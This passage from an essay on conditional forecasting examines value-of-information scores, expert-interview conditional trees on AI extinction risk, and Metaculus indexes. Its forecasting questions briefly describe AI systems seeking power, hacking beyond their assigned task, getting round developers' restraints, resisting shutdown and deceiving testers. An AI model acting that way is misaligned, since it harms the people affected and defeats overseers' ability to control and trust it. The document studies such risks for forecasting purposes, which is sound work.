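
without one. A minister who read these numbers as effects could "reduce" the risk from 18% to 13% by closing the evaluators down, which would guarantee that no report appeared. The models would be just as dangerous as before. If developers would have fixed the problem after a report, the risk would go up.

A forecaster can expose the mistake by also conditioning on the abilities. If the models have them, the risk is 30% with or without a report, so the report matters only as evidence of them. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links between their questions to be causal, and Metaculus says that two events with a common cause can make a good pair. Most participants in the study of AI risk also seem to have considered everything that a "yes" would suggest about the world in 2030. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to which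 policies would help.

### Answers that repeat each other

You can't simply add the VOI scores of different sub-questions. Suppose the forecaster also considers whether an official report at the end of 2028 will list a legal power to forbid AI releases. The answer will almost always match the answer about the Act, so this question also has a POM VOI of about 14%. Knowing both answers is still worth only about 14%, because the second adds almost no information to the first.

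In the study of AI risk, participants forecast the METR question twice with slightly different wording, once in ten minutes and once in about an hour. Both versions were among the concerned group's five most informative questions due by 2030, but adding the two versions' scores would count one finding twice. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that it didn't know how strongly its sub-questions were correlated, so it couldn't say how people would change their forecasts if they learned several answers at once.

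Sub-questions that are worthless individually can also be decisive together. Suppose two emergency services each toss a coin to choose between two incompatible radio systems, and they can cooperate only if they choose the same one. Learning one service's choice leaves the chance of cooperation at 50%, but learning both settles whether they can cooperate. A search that kept only questions with a high individual VOI would discard both.

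Measuring a pair of sub-questions properly requires a forecast of $U$ for each of the four combinations of answers, and the probability of each combination. Ten sub-questions have 1,024 combinations, too many to estimate by hand, so researchers have to assume that some sub-questions don't affect each other or use only a few sub-questions.

### Saying how you will update, and updating

VOI depends on forecasters knowing how they would react to news, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. The concerned participants often didn't expect particular policies to affect their forecasts much. Yet when policymakers began to pay more attention to AI during the project, some of them lowered their forecasts and cited that attention as the reason.

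Their answers could also change with further thought. One sub-question was whether AI systems would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant would have put the risk of catastrophe at 37% after such incidents, above the group's initial 25%. In the one-hour version the figure was 17%, so the same incidents would have lowered the estimate instead of raising it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

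Some of this may come from people imagining different events. When asked about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture one that holds off a government, while a sceptic pictures a laboratory demonstration that only just meets the criteria. They could state very different updates in advance and then react the same way to what actually happened. More precise criteria would reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

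A mismatch doesn't always mean the original forecast was wrong, because $P(U|c)$ assumes that participants learn only that $c$ happened, and by 2030 they will have learned much else. A fair test would be to ask participants for $P(U)$ just before and just after each answer becomes public. This works only if the answer is a surprise, and a law or a test result often becomes gradually more predictable over months.

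### Exposing people's models

Conditional forecasts can be useful even if nobody trusts the final probability. Two forecasters may both put the chance of a "ready" verdict at 10%, while one would move to 30% if the Act passed and the other would stay at 10%. Their conditional forecasts reveal a disagreement about whether legal powers matter, years before the Act could make their overall forecasts differ.

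*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* argues that conditional forecasting could help experts in particular. Top forecasters have often outscored people who know far more about a subject because, the essay says, they are better at turning what they know into numbers. Similarly, farmers understand agriculture better than traders do, but don't seem to be better at trading crop futures. Asking experts how each of several events would change their forecast might bring out knowledge that a single probability doesn't show. The method takes time, so the essay recommends it for important questions on which even experts disagree about causes, such as the effects of a new technology.

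In one of its examples, an expert first gives $U$ a 10% chance, then considers a related event and gives answers that imply 13%. (For example, the expert might give the event a 20% chance, and give $U$ a 45% chance if the event happens and 5% if it doesn't.) The essay counts this as progress because the expert has clarified what they think. That may be right, but thinking about a vivid event can also make $U$ seem more likely than it is, and we can't tell from the numbers which forecast is better.

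The essay's formula also gives higher scores for such changes of mind. It compares the conditional forecasts with the original $P(U)$ even when they are inconsistent with it, and counts the inconsistency as evidence that the sub-question was informative. Suppose someone starts at 10%, thinks about $c$, and then says 13% whether the answer is "yes" or "no". Their own forecasts imply that $c$ has no bearing on $U$, but the formula gives $c$ a POM VOI of 1.4%. That is higher than most sub-questions scored in the study of AI risk. The study avoided this problem by calculating the fourth number from the other three.

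A more serious objection is that using a shared list of sub-questions assumes everyone divides up the world the same way. One person may think a government is either competent or not, so asking how it would handle a pandemic is nearly the same as asking how it would handle an AI incident. Another may see no connection between the two. If a researcher supplies the list, both have to describe their thinking in the researcher's terms. The essay proposes that each person draw a tree of sub-questions and then forecast on the other's, which shows whether they disagree about the numbers or about which questions belong in the tree.

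Some disagreements may not break down into forecastable sub-questions. The sceptics in the study generally distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. These views about how to reason affect almost every conditional forecast a person makes. A researcher could see their influence in the forecasts without finding a sub-question whose answer would settle which way of reasoning is better.

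## Conditional trees: asking experts what would change their minds

VOI can show which of two sub-questions is more informative, but someone has to think of good sub-questions first. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what they might see in the coming decades that would most change their forecasts. McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into forecasting questions and measured how informative forecasters found them.

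The ultimate question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. This is narrower than the definition of existential catastrophe in the institute's study of sceptics and worriers, which also included a very long collapse.

A conditional tree is a simple Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that link them. Each link shows the factor by which one event, if it happens, multiplies the probability of the next. In the paper's made-up example, the ultimate question is whether someone will catch a disease. Learning that the person is vaccinated halves the probability, and then learning that they were exposed multiplies it by 3.5. A probability of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

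### An hour with an expert

The team interviewed 24 people one at a time: 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters. It wanted a mix of views but found its experts through funders and contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, the median expert had said 3%. The team included the superforecasters partly because their estimates were low.

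The interviewer spent up to ten minutes explaining conditional trees and offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The expert then gave a probability of extinction by 2100. The expert could give a rough number but not an answer like "very likely if we do nothing", because the rest of the interview needed a forecast that already accounted for what people might do.

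Next, the interviewer asked the expert to brainstorm events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would most raise this probability. The interviewer read the ideas back and asked the expert to pick the best one or combine several into a single yes-or-no event. The expert then gave a new probability of extinction, assuming this event had happened. They repeated the exercise for two later dates, at first 2050 and 2070, while the interviewer drew the tree on a shared screen. These dates didn't suit experts who expected AI to advance quickly, so the team began letting experts choose their own.

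The 10% rule was looser than it sounds, because an expert could judge a later event assuming the earlier ones had happened. Three events that each have a 10% chance, given the earlier ones, have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of all happening. Interviewers also noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events over milder, likelier ones. The interviewers generally didn't ask how likely the chosen event was, although VOI depends on it, and later said they should have.

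The same script could work for the British readiness verdict. An official who gives it a 10% chance might say a law allowing a public body to forbid AI releases would raise this to 30%. If asked what could raise it further by 2029, the official might answer that the body would have to use its power against a large company and win in court. The readiness tree has no question about such a court case, and its author might not have thought of one.

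### From a worry to resolution criteria

The experts didn't have to write precise questions. A separate team wrote the questions from the interview notes, using a template that required them to compare several versions of each question, look for likely false positives and false negatives, and consider how much forecasters would have to read and remember. The team could also change a threshold or drop a condition if one answer would otherwise be almost certain.

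One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI would leave many people "locked out of control of their own destiny" in some important administrative matter, for example by blacklisting them. This would cause significant harm, and the authorities would respond badly, with "security theater" or a clumsy workaround. A clairvoyant could not say whether this had happened without asking how many people count as "many", which administrative matters are important and what makes a response bad.

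The final question resolves "yes" if AI systems do any one of these things in a single country by 2030:

- keep at least 1% of the population from a meaningful share of their money for a year, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of economic output for as long;
- stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election;
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months;
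- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for three months;
- legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year.

The writers gave real figures for comparison, such as the nearly 800,000 accounts that British banks froze in 2019/2020 over suspected financial crime. Britain has nearly 70 million people, so 1% is about 700,000. If fraud-detection software had made those decisions, and the accounts had belonged to different people and stayed frozen for a year, the question might have resolved "yes" because of ordinary banking. The criteria are clear enough to forecast, but something much more mundane than what the expert had in mind could meet them.

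They also leave out the bad response, which may be the most important part. When the Forecasting Research Institute published a summary of the study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely with the warning shot as without it. He pointed out that a frightening incident might reduce the risk by making governments and companies take it seriously. The institute replied that only four to six experts had rated each question, and that these experts might not expect people to react strongly to this kind of harm. It also pointed to its adversarial collaboration, where the worried group's one-hour forecasts on deadly AI incidents had shown the effect Aldred described.

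The missing condition makes Aldred's question harder to answer. The original expert described an incident followed by a poor response, which is worse news than the incident alone. Raters of the final question had to guess how people would respond, and we don't know what each of them assumed. Their assumptions could matter a lot. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gave a 66% chance of extinction if AI caused a catastrophe and the response was insufficient, but 4% if the response was adequate. Hardly anyone had traded, so these figures are more an illustration than evidence.

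### Choosing which questions to rate

The interviews produced 75 questions, although the study's list marks 15 as not completed, three of them because they were too similar to others. To avoid rating all 75 carefully, the team asked eight superforecasters to forecast each question in about a minute. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views stood in for them and picked the questions they thought those experts would find most informative.

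McCaslin and colleagues kept nine questions that scored well in this round and two drawn at random from those in the bottom half for both groups, then added two popular questions from Metaculus. The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these 13 questions. A later survey gave them eight more popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold and two interview questions that the filter had rejected. In total, they rated 13 interview questions and 10 platform questions.

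Eleven experts also gave ratings, but they had less time and answered only three or six questions each. They put the chance of extinction at 16.8% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

The filter worked badly. For questions due by 2030, the stand-ins' rankings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' scores, so reversing the rankings might have worked better. One of the questions drawn at random from the bottom half, about AI buying goods on its own, came second with the experts. The superforecasters were also inconsistent with themselves, with a correlation of only 0.03 between the informativeness scores from their one-minute and 20-minute answers on the 2030 questions. Every superforecaster who gave a one-minute answer scored the question about deep learning revenue as worthless, but two months later it came second.

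The superforecasters' highest-scoring question was one the filter had rejected. It asked whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people within a year, and whether experts would then judge that the world's response had barely reduced the risk of a repeat. In the snap round, the question had the highest average score among the later questions, but most of that score came from one person, and the filter used medians. The final results used averages, so that one person's score was enough to put the question first.

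### How little one answer would settle

The table shows the five highest-scoring questions for each group. The scores are average POM VOI, the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is inadequate | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
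| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| A developer shuts down an AI that has sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts say a virus that could threaten human extinction is feasible and could be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
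| A machine matches graduate students in a two-hour exam (from Metaculus) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters expected the answer to even their best question to remove only about 6% of their uncertainty. The experts expected about 15% from theirs, but its answer won't be known until 2070. Among questions due by 2030, the highest scores were 3.55% and 1.26%.

Single opinions account for much of the results. The 3.55% score for the lock-out question includes one person's score of 25%. That person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. This very unlikely event therefore contributed 0.05% (0.5% times 10%), or half of their original estimate. The other seven thought the event much more likely but, on average, would hardly have changed their forecasts. Without the outlier, the score would be about 0.5%. The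 same person had scored the question at 1.8% in the snap round.

McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that, in a group this small, one unusual rater may represent a real body of opinion. That is possible, but this rater's scores changed so much between rounds that they may not reflect even the rater's own settled view. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found no statistically significant difference between any two questions' average scores, so the order of the table could easily change with different raters.

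With that caution, the two groups do seem to have looked for different things. The superforecasters mostly preferred questions about visible harm. The experts cared more about whether anyone had learned to align powerful AI, and gave their two highest scores to questions about this. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the two groups could end up further apart. The experts would raise their estimates of extinction by about half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, perhaps because they took the absence of aligned AGI to mean that nobody had built AGI at all.

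The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar split in its adversarial collaboration, where the worried group's most informative questions were mainly about alignment and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and displays of power-seeking by AI. The two findings aren't independent, because all eight superforecasters had taken part in that project and the researchers recruited the experts from its list of candidates. The interview study also can't show whether the difference comes from expertise or from worry, since all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical.

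Experts also learned more from questions with later due dates. Scores averaged 5.9% for questions due after 2030 and 0.63% for those due by 2030 (p = .043). This is a problem for anyone hoping to use short-term questions as early warnings.

### Putting several answers together

Knowing the answers to several questions could resolve more uncertainty than knowing the answer to one, as long as the answers don't overlap. To test this, the team asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" for four of their top questions: the lock-out, the viruses, the million deaths and the shutdown. Seven of the eight replied, giving the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if that combination occurred. The experts didn't do this exercise, so the study's only complete conditional tree comes from the superforecasters.

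The superforecasters would multiply their estimated chance of extinction by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did. A simpler version of the tree uses only the viruses and the million deaths. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, which would raise their estimate from 0.94% to 6.2%. If neither happened, it would fall by about half.

The superforecasters' starting estimate of 0.94% was almost four times the 0.25% from the earlier survey. Between the surveys, before any of the four questions resolved, one superforecaster had moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest that these two may have reacted to events or to the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. The whole survey had only two questions where a "yes" would change the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of about four on average, and in both cases the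 average depended on one person.

### Nine times as informative as what?

The study's main result is that the interview questions were, on average, more informative to the superforecasters than already popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold. They were nine times as informative for questions due by 2030 (p = .025) and eleven times for later ones, though the later difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions.

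The interview questions due by 2030 averaged 1.2%, so the platform questions must have averaged a little over 0.1%. Without the one extreme answer about the lock-out, the ratio would fall from nine to about six. The interview questions would still have a large advantage, but over platform questions that scored very low.

The comparison questions set a low standard. The researchers mainly chose ones that many people had answered, such as whether AI will make a full-length film, beat a top grandmaster at chess while using only a language model, or win at robot football. People answer these because they find them interesting, and nobody had chosen them for what they would reveal about extinction. Most of the interview questions had at least passed a filter for informativeness, even if a poor one.

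A fairer test would put several hundred platform questions through the same filter and compare the best from each set. The two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half scored 0.14% on average, while the ten platform questions averaged 0.12%. Two questions from the bottom half are limited evidence about all 75, but the result suggests that some of the advantage may come from selecting questions and not from interviewing experts.

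The ninefold advantage also holds only for sceptical superforecasters. Experts rated just two of the platform questions. One scored poorly, but the other, about an exam between a machine and graduate students, scored higher than nine of the 11 interview questions the experts saw.

The evidence is stronger that interviews bring up new subjects. Alignment and harm caused by AI each made up about 20% of the category labels on the interview questions, compared with 12% and 7% on the platform questions. McCaslin also checked 31 alignment ideas from the interviews against the existing questions. She judged that the platforms had wholly or mostly covered two, partly covered 12, and mostly or entirely missed 17. This was one researcher's judgement of her own project, but an author working alone would probably overlook gaps like these.

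### The criteria meet 2025 and 2026

Nobody yet knows whether the questions were informative, because the raters only predicted how much the answers would change their minds. The researchers suggest asking the raters again once questions start to resolve in 2030. But the study has a question on AI revenue and another on AI agents acting outside their authorised scope, and both topics are already current issues.

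The revenue question is whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, will at least double over each two-year period between 2023 and 2030. Any one of four named market research firms can supply the figures. Grand View Research, one of the four, forecast growth of 33.5% a year in its *Deep Learning Market Size, Share, & Trends Analysis Report*, with revenue reaching $526.7 billion in 2030. Doubling every two years takes growth of about 41% a year, so on this forecast the answer would be "no".

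The question could resolve "no" despite a boom at the leading AI companies, because the firms' totals also cover such things as hardware and image recognition. If a company that sells a chatbot tripled its sales in a year, those totals might grow much more slowly. The rule about each two-year period could also cause a false negative. If revenue quadrupled from 2023 to 2025, quadrupled again by 2027 and then grew by 90% by 2029, it would be about 30 times its original level, but the question would still resolve "no". Doubling every two years would resolve it "yes" with a rise of only about eightfold by 2029. The total rise would therefore be a better measure of how fast AI is becoming commercially important.

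On Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024), 29 forecasters put the chance at 40% in August 2025, after their forecast moved 21 points in a week. The superforecasters in the study had put it at 33% and the experts at 17%.

The shutdown question has the opposite problem. Manifold's version, *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, resolves "yes" if developers try to "disable or destroy" an AI that cost at least $5 million to develop, after it has shown any one of seven behaviours. These include hacking, acquiring a lot of computing power and getting round its developers' attempts to restrain it.

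Suppose a company tells its agents to attack a practice target, and they also break into another firm's computers. The company stops them and suspends work on the model for two weeks while it improves its controls. Hacking is on the list, although someone could argue that agents told to hack weren't acting autonomously. It's less clear whether the suspension counts as disabling the system. Stopping every running copy arguably does, but the company still has the model and plans to use it again. On a loose reading, this incident would resolve the question more than 20 years early.

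The question probably shouldn't resolve "yes" when an agent breaks into a server only because a file it needs for its task is there. The expert who suggested the question was thinking of power-seeking that leads to conflict and forces a shutdown, but the criteria cover only what the AI did, not why. If a "yes" came from a case like this, few people would make the update they had in mind when they rated the question. The obvious fix is to require the developer to withdraw the model permanently, but then the question would resolve "no" if a company caught a model seriously trying to gain power and retrained it instead of deleting it.

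A third question, on deception, has an even looser clause. The original expert imagined an AI doing something bad or deceptive after release, with an investigation concluding that it was no accident. The final criteria also accept a public statement from a leading company that one of its most advanced models behaved deceptively. A report that an unreleased model had misled its testers in a contrived laboratory experiment could be enough, even if it caused no harm. Experts gave the question a 66% chance of resolving yes, and superforecasters gave it 32%. Part of that gap may come from how closely each group read the clause about company statements.

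### The effort, and trying it elsewhere

A question-writing team with fewer resources would struggle to repeat all this. McCaslin and colleagues call the labour required a primary limitation of the method and expect that one or two questions per interview would usually be enough. Experts were happy to talk for an hour but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. Many of the forecasters also gave inconsistent answers at first, putting the chance of both the event and extinction above the chance of extinction overall, and the survey software had to ask them to try again.

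The researchers put the ultimate question and four of the most informative questions on Metaculus and Manifold, partly to see whether anyone would answer them. They suspected that long, technical questions would be less fun, and early figures suggest they were right. The Metaculus question *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* had 12 forecasters two months after it opened, while the popular Metaculus questions for which the study gives figures had between 263 and 424.

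Small crowds make the conditional forecasts unreliable. Manifold forecasters put the chance of extinction at 34% with the lock-out and 8% without it. They put the chance of the lock-out at 34% in *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which implies an overall chance of extinction of about 17%. The same calculation for the shutdown, using its 66% probability, gives 34%. Both results estimate the same thing, so they should match. The prices come from different dates between May 2025 and May 2026, but a more active market would probably have left a smaller gap.

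The institute has also used conditional trees outside AI, in an experiment on the results of baseball games. McCaslin and colleagues mention the experiment but don't give its findings. They would like to see the method used on nuclear policy and climate change, and particularly in fields where the important answers come sooner. In baseball, forecasters could say before a game how much an early home run would change their prediction, and researchers could check a few hours later whether it did.

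## Indexes: adding the answers into one number

Conditional trees need long interviews and several rounds of forecasting, and combining just four answers meant asking superforecasters about 16 possible outcomes. In January 2025 Metaculus introduced a much quicker method called an index, which weights and adds the forecasts on several sub-questions to produce a single number. In *Announcing Indexes*, Hickman (2025) credits conditional trees and Cultivate Labs' issue trees as influences. But someone building an index can skip the conditional forecasts and doesn't have to define the ultimate question strictly.

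Chevalier's *Predictions as Public Works Project* gives Metaculus' reasons for wanting indexes. When people try to make a question such as "Will the EU be thriving in 2030?" precise, it usually ends up either too narrow to be useful or too poorly specified to forecast. An index is made of precise questions, and its author expresses the vague idea by choosing and weighting them. Because the questions and weights are public, a critic can object to a particular weight instead of arguing about what "thriving" means.

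### Three questions for an oracle

Metaculus' first index was about AGI readiness. In November 2024, Metaculus ran a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, where participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030. They chose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived. They then made the questions more specific, criticised and defended them, and discarded the weaker ones. Finally, each participant distributed ten points among the remaining questions, and eight came out as the most informative.

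Two questions tied for first place. One was about legislation that would require transparency, third-party audits and compliance with responsible scaling policies, which are companies' own published commitments about the safeguards they will have in place before developing or releasing more capable models. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

Turning these ideas into forecasting questions made them narrower. The incident list became Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents related to AI safety* (2025), which covers only the US government and only 1 January 2030. Another component is *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025), by the Metaculus user sandman. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and the evaluation must look for dangerous capabilities. A third component, Metaculus'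 *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier lab*, covers joint research on alignment or safety. Metaculus also planned a question on whether a global treaty would set up ways to distribute the benefits of AI before 2 January 2030.

By July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes. The AGI index still had eight questions, an AI Diffusion Index had 21 questions about how quickly society would take up new AI capabilities, and a U.S. Democracy Threat Index had 40. The list didn't include two indexes that Hickman had said were coming, one on AI for the public good and one on China's AI capabilities.

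### What the number means

Hickman describes the AGI index as a weighted average on a scale from −100 to 100, but doesn't write out the formula. The simplest one that fits her description is

$$I = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_i\,(2p_i-1)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability forecasters give to a "yes" on question $i$, and $w_i$ is the question's weight. The sign $s_i$ is +1 if a "yes" is good news and −1 if it is bad news. The expression $2p-1$ rescales the probability so that a certain "yes" becomes 1, a certain "no" becomes −1, and a 50% forecast becomes 0.

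An invented index with three questions shows how this works.

| Question | Forecast | Weight | Good answer | $s(2p-1)$ | Times weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a law require audits? | 20% | 3 | Yes | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Will the government publish a list of incidents? | 70% | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Will a company release an untested model? | 40% | 1 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last column adds up to −0.8. Dividing by the total weight of 6 and multiplying by 100 gives −13.

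Hickman calls the index's current value "in some sense" a forecast of its value once all its questions have resolved. With this formula, it is exactly the average final value that forecasters should expect, whether or not the answers are independent. Adding 100 to the −13 and dividing by 200 gives 43%, the share of the total weight that forecasters expect to go to good answers.

That 43% isn't the probability of being ready. If the three answers were independent and readiness required all of them to be good, its probability would be $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.6$, or about 8%. If any one good answer were enough, it would be about 90%. To get a probability of readiness from the index, somebody would have to decide which combinations of answers count as ready, a decision the author of an index can avoid.

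The final index can't be −13 either, because with weights of 3, 2 and 1 it can only finish at −100, −67, −33, 0, 33, 67 or 100. If the answers are independent, the most likely result is 0, at 36%, and the index has a 54% chance of finishing at 0 or above. An index of −13 therefore doesn't mean that things will probably turn out badly.

Very different situations can also produce the same score. An index is 0 if every forecast is 50%. It is also 0 if half the weight is on laws that are certain to pass and half on safeguards that are certain to fail, or if everything depends on one election that will move the index to either 100 or −100. A government would need to prepare differently in each case.

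### Whose weights?

The weights are opinions, and they can affect whether the index looks like good or bad news. If someone thought untested models mattered most and swapped the weights of 3 and 1 in the example, the index would go from −13 to +13 with no change in the forecasts. Hickman invites people to disagree with the workshop's weights, and says that an author could base weights on VOI or make them completely "vibes-based". Publishing the weights lets readers recalculate the index with their own. Metaculus could also show the range of scores that individual participants' weights would give, since a score that is positive under everyone's weights is more trustworthy than one that changes sign.

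Another problem is that the workshop participants chose questions for how informative they were, which isn't the same as how important they are for readiness. As Hickman notes, asking an oracle something you already know would be a waste. If everyone were sure that no country would have a working plan to shut down a dangerous AI system, nobody would ask about it, and the gap wouldn't lower the index. For the same reason, a safeguard that is certain to be in place wouldn't raise it. The index therefore makes more sense as a way to track changes in what was uncertain in 2024, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that the world is halfway to being ready.

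The 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains that weights in a sum act as rates of exchange. If two components have equal weights, a ten-point fall in one forecast exactly cancels a ten-point rise in the other. A vote on informativeness doesn't settle whether they should cancel. Participants who gave the incident list and the audit law the same number of points may have wanted to know both answers equally, without thinking that either could make up for the other.

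Metaculus' index of threats to American democracy is an average with no explicit weights. According to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, it averages the probabilities across what were then 39 questions, and a higher value is worse. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, chose the questions, each of which asks whether a specific event will happen within a two-year period. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports that the value expected for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%, which means forecasters went from expecting about 18 of the 39 events to expecting about 15.

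Even when an index weights its questions equally, someone has to choose them. A commenter called Larks objected that left-wing academics had listed things they feared the Trump administration would do, and had left out questions that might make it look better or its predecessor worse. Metaculus replied that Bright Line Watch had also harshly criticised the Biden administration, and that during Trump's first term the group's experts had rated American democracy less pessimistically than the public did.

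Astral Codex Ten gives an example of why such a bias is hard to rule out. A question about bribery counts buying an official's cryptocurrency as a possible bribe. Without this, the index would have missed a kind of corruption so far found mainly among Republicans, but including it raises the question of whether Bright Line Watch searched as hard for kinds found mainly among Democrats. Astral Codex Ten also distrusts the index's values for 2021 to 2024, because Bright Line Watch chose the questions in 2025 and may have favored new threats over things that had already happened.

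The same could be true of readiness. People at an AI conference in 2024 thought about audits, incident lists and cooperation between labs. A workshop of trade unionists or hospital managers would have produced a different index, perhaps with more questions about jobs or emergency services. Astral Codex Ten suggests that biases matter less as a fixed set of questions ages, because the people who wrote the questions couldn't have tailored them to later events. But the questions also become less relevant with age, and a readiness index that resolves in 2030 leaves little time for its authors' biases to fade.

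### Strengths that hide weaknesses

Adding up components allows success in one area to hide failure in another. The OECD handbook illustrates this with two countries scored on four indicators. One gets 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other gets 6 on all four. Both average 6, although the first does very badly on three of the four.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, penalises such imbalances. The first country gets the fourth root of 21, or about 2.1, while the second still gets 6. The United Nations Development Programme switched to a geometric mean in 2010 for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Under the ordinary average it used before, a country could fully offset a short life expectancy with a high income.

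Readiness seems to need something similar. A country might have a 95% chance of a good answer on each of law, incident response and economic adjustment, but only a 5% chance on technical safeguards. With equal weights, its index would be 45. A country with a 72.5% chance on all four would also score 45, though many people would feel much safer there. The geometric mean of the probabilities is about 46% for the first country and 72.5% for the second.

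A geometric mean stops working once a yes-or-no question resolves badly, because that component becomes 0 and makes the whole index 0, whatever the other answers are. A missing incident list would have the same effect as a complete failure of every safeguard. The Human Development Index avoids this problem in practice because no country has a life expectancy or income low enough to bring its score to 0. A geometric mean of forecasts also isn't a forecast of the final geometric mean, so the index would lose its one clear interpretation.

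A simpler remedy is to keep the sum but publish each area's score beside it. In the example, readers would see that the unbalanced country had three scores of 90 and one of −90. An author who thought one component was indispensable could also leave it out of the average and publish its forecast separately.

### Overlaps and targets

Several components may depend on the same event. An effective law on outside testing would produce a good answer to a question about legislation, and probably also to one about whether models are released without an evaluation. Suppose an index has eight equally weighted questions, and such a law raised the first forecast from 30% to 100% and cut the second from 75% to 20%. The index would rise by 31 points, compared with 20 if the question about releases weren't included.

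The workshop participants wanted their questions to be as independent as possible, so they discussed how correlated the questions were. Some overlap can be useful. For example, one question could be whether a law will pass, and another whether companies will do what it requires. A law that nobody enforced would improve only the first forecast, so keeping both questions shows whether companies comply. Overlap does more harm when questions measure nearly the same thing. Bright Line Watch has one question on whether losing candidates for governor or senator will refuse to concede and another on whether the losing presidential candidate will, and both come under the principle that losers should concede.

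One way to limit double counting is to average the questions within each area and then average the areas. The democracy index covers six areas but takes a plain average of all its questions, so an area with ten questions counts twice as much as one with five. Grouping doesn't remove correlations between areas, which make very high or very low final scores more likely but don't change the index's expected value.

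If people start to care about an index, they have a reason to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, a government could publish a web page listing a dozen minor incidents, or the frontier labs could arrange a few token research projects so that each lab had a partner. This is mainly a danger when a component is evidence of readiness rather than part of it, the distinction made earlier for issue trees. If a government gives a regulator the power to stop a release just to raise its score, it has still made the country readier.

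Others might target the forecasts themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus combines its users' answers with a median that gives recent ones more weight. The essay raised the concern that a hundred partisans could join and answer every democracy question pessimistically. Metaculus replied that it had good security and that medians resist such attacks better than averages do. The AGI components would be easier to attack, because the question about labs working together had only 51 forecasters in June 2026. So far, the best protection is probably the lack of interest in the index.

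### If AGI arrives in 2030

The index is about whether the world would be prepared for AGI if it arrived in 2030. The workshop participants assumed that arrival date when they chose the component questions, but the questions don't include it as a condition. Forecasters who answer the question about the incident list are therefore giving an overall probability, across futures where AGI arrives in 2027, 2030, 2060 or never.

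Let $A$ be the event that AGI arrives in 2030 and $Y$ a "yes" on one component. Calculating the index requires $P(Y|A)$, but Metaculus collects the overall $P(Y)$.

Suppose $P(A)$ is 10% and forecasters give the incident list a 60% chance overall. If they think AGI in 2030 would follow several years of alarming incidents, they might give the list a 90% chance in futures with AGI in 2030 and about 57% in all others. If they instead expect companies racing to AGI to lobby successfully against the list, they might give it a 20% chance in futures with AGI in 2030 and about 64% in all others. The overall forecast is 60% both times, but the component should contribute +80 to the index (before weighting) in the first case and −60 in the second.

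The components therefore can't answer the index's question unless they have little to do with when AGI arrives. Laws and safety research probably do depend on it, since politicians and companies react to what AI can do. Another problem is that AGI could arrive before the components are measured. The latest Metaculus median for its stricter AGI question is November 2030, so forecasters must give a substantial chance to AGI before 2030. If it arrived in 2028, an incident list that existed in January 2030 wouldn't show whether the world had been prepared.

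Metaculus already has conditional pairs, which could help. In one pair, 15 forecasters estimated the date of AGI depending on whether three AI labs would constrain their systems' capabilities before 2026. The median was May 2030 if the labs did and April 2028 if they didn't. The labs didn't, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. For the readiness index, the condition would have to be the arrival of AGI. Forecasters would estimate the chance of an incident list if AGI arrived in 2030 and again if it didn't. But if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving that year, there would be a 90% chance that Metaculus would annul the forecasts that assume it arrives, which are the ones it most wants.

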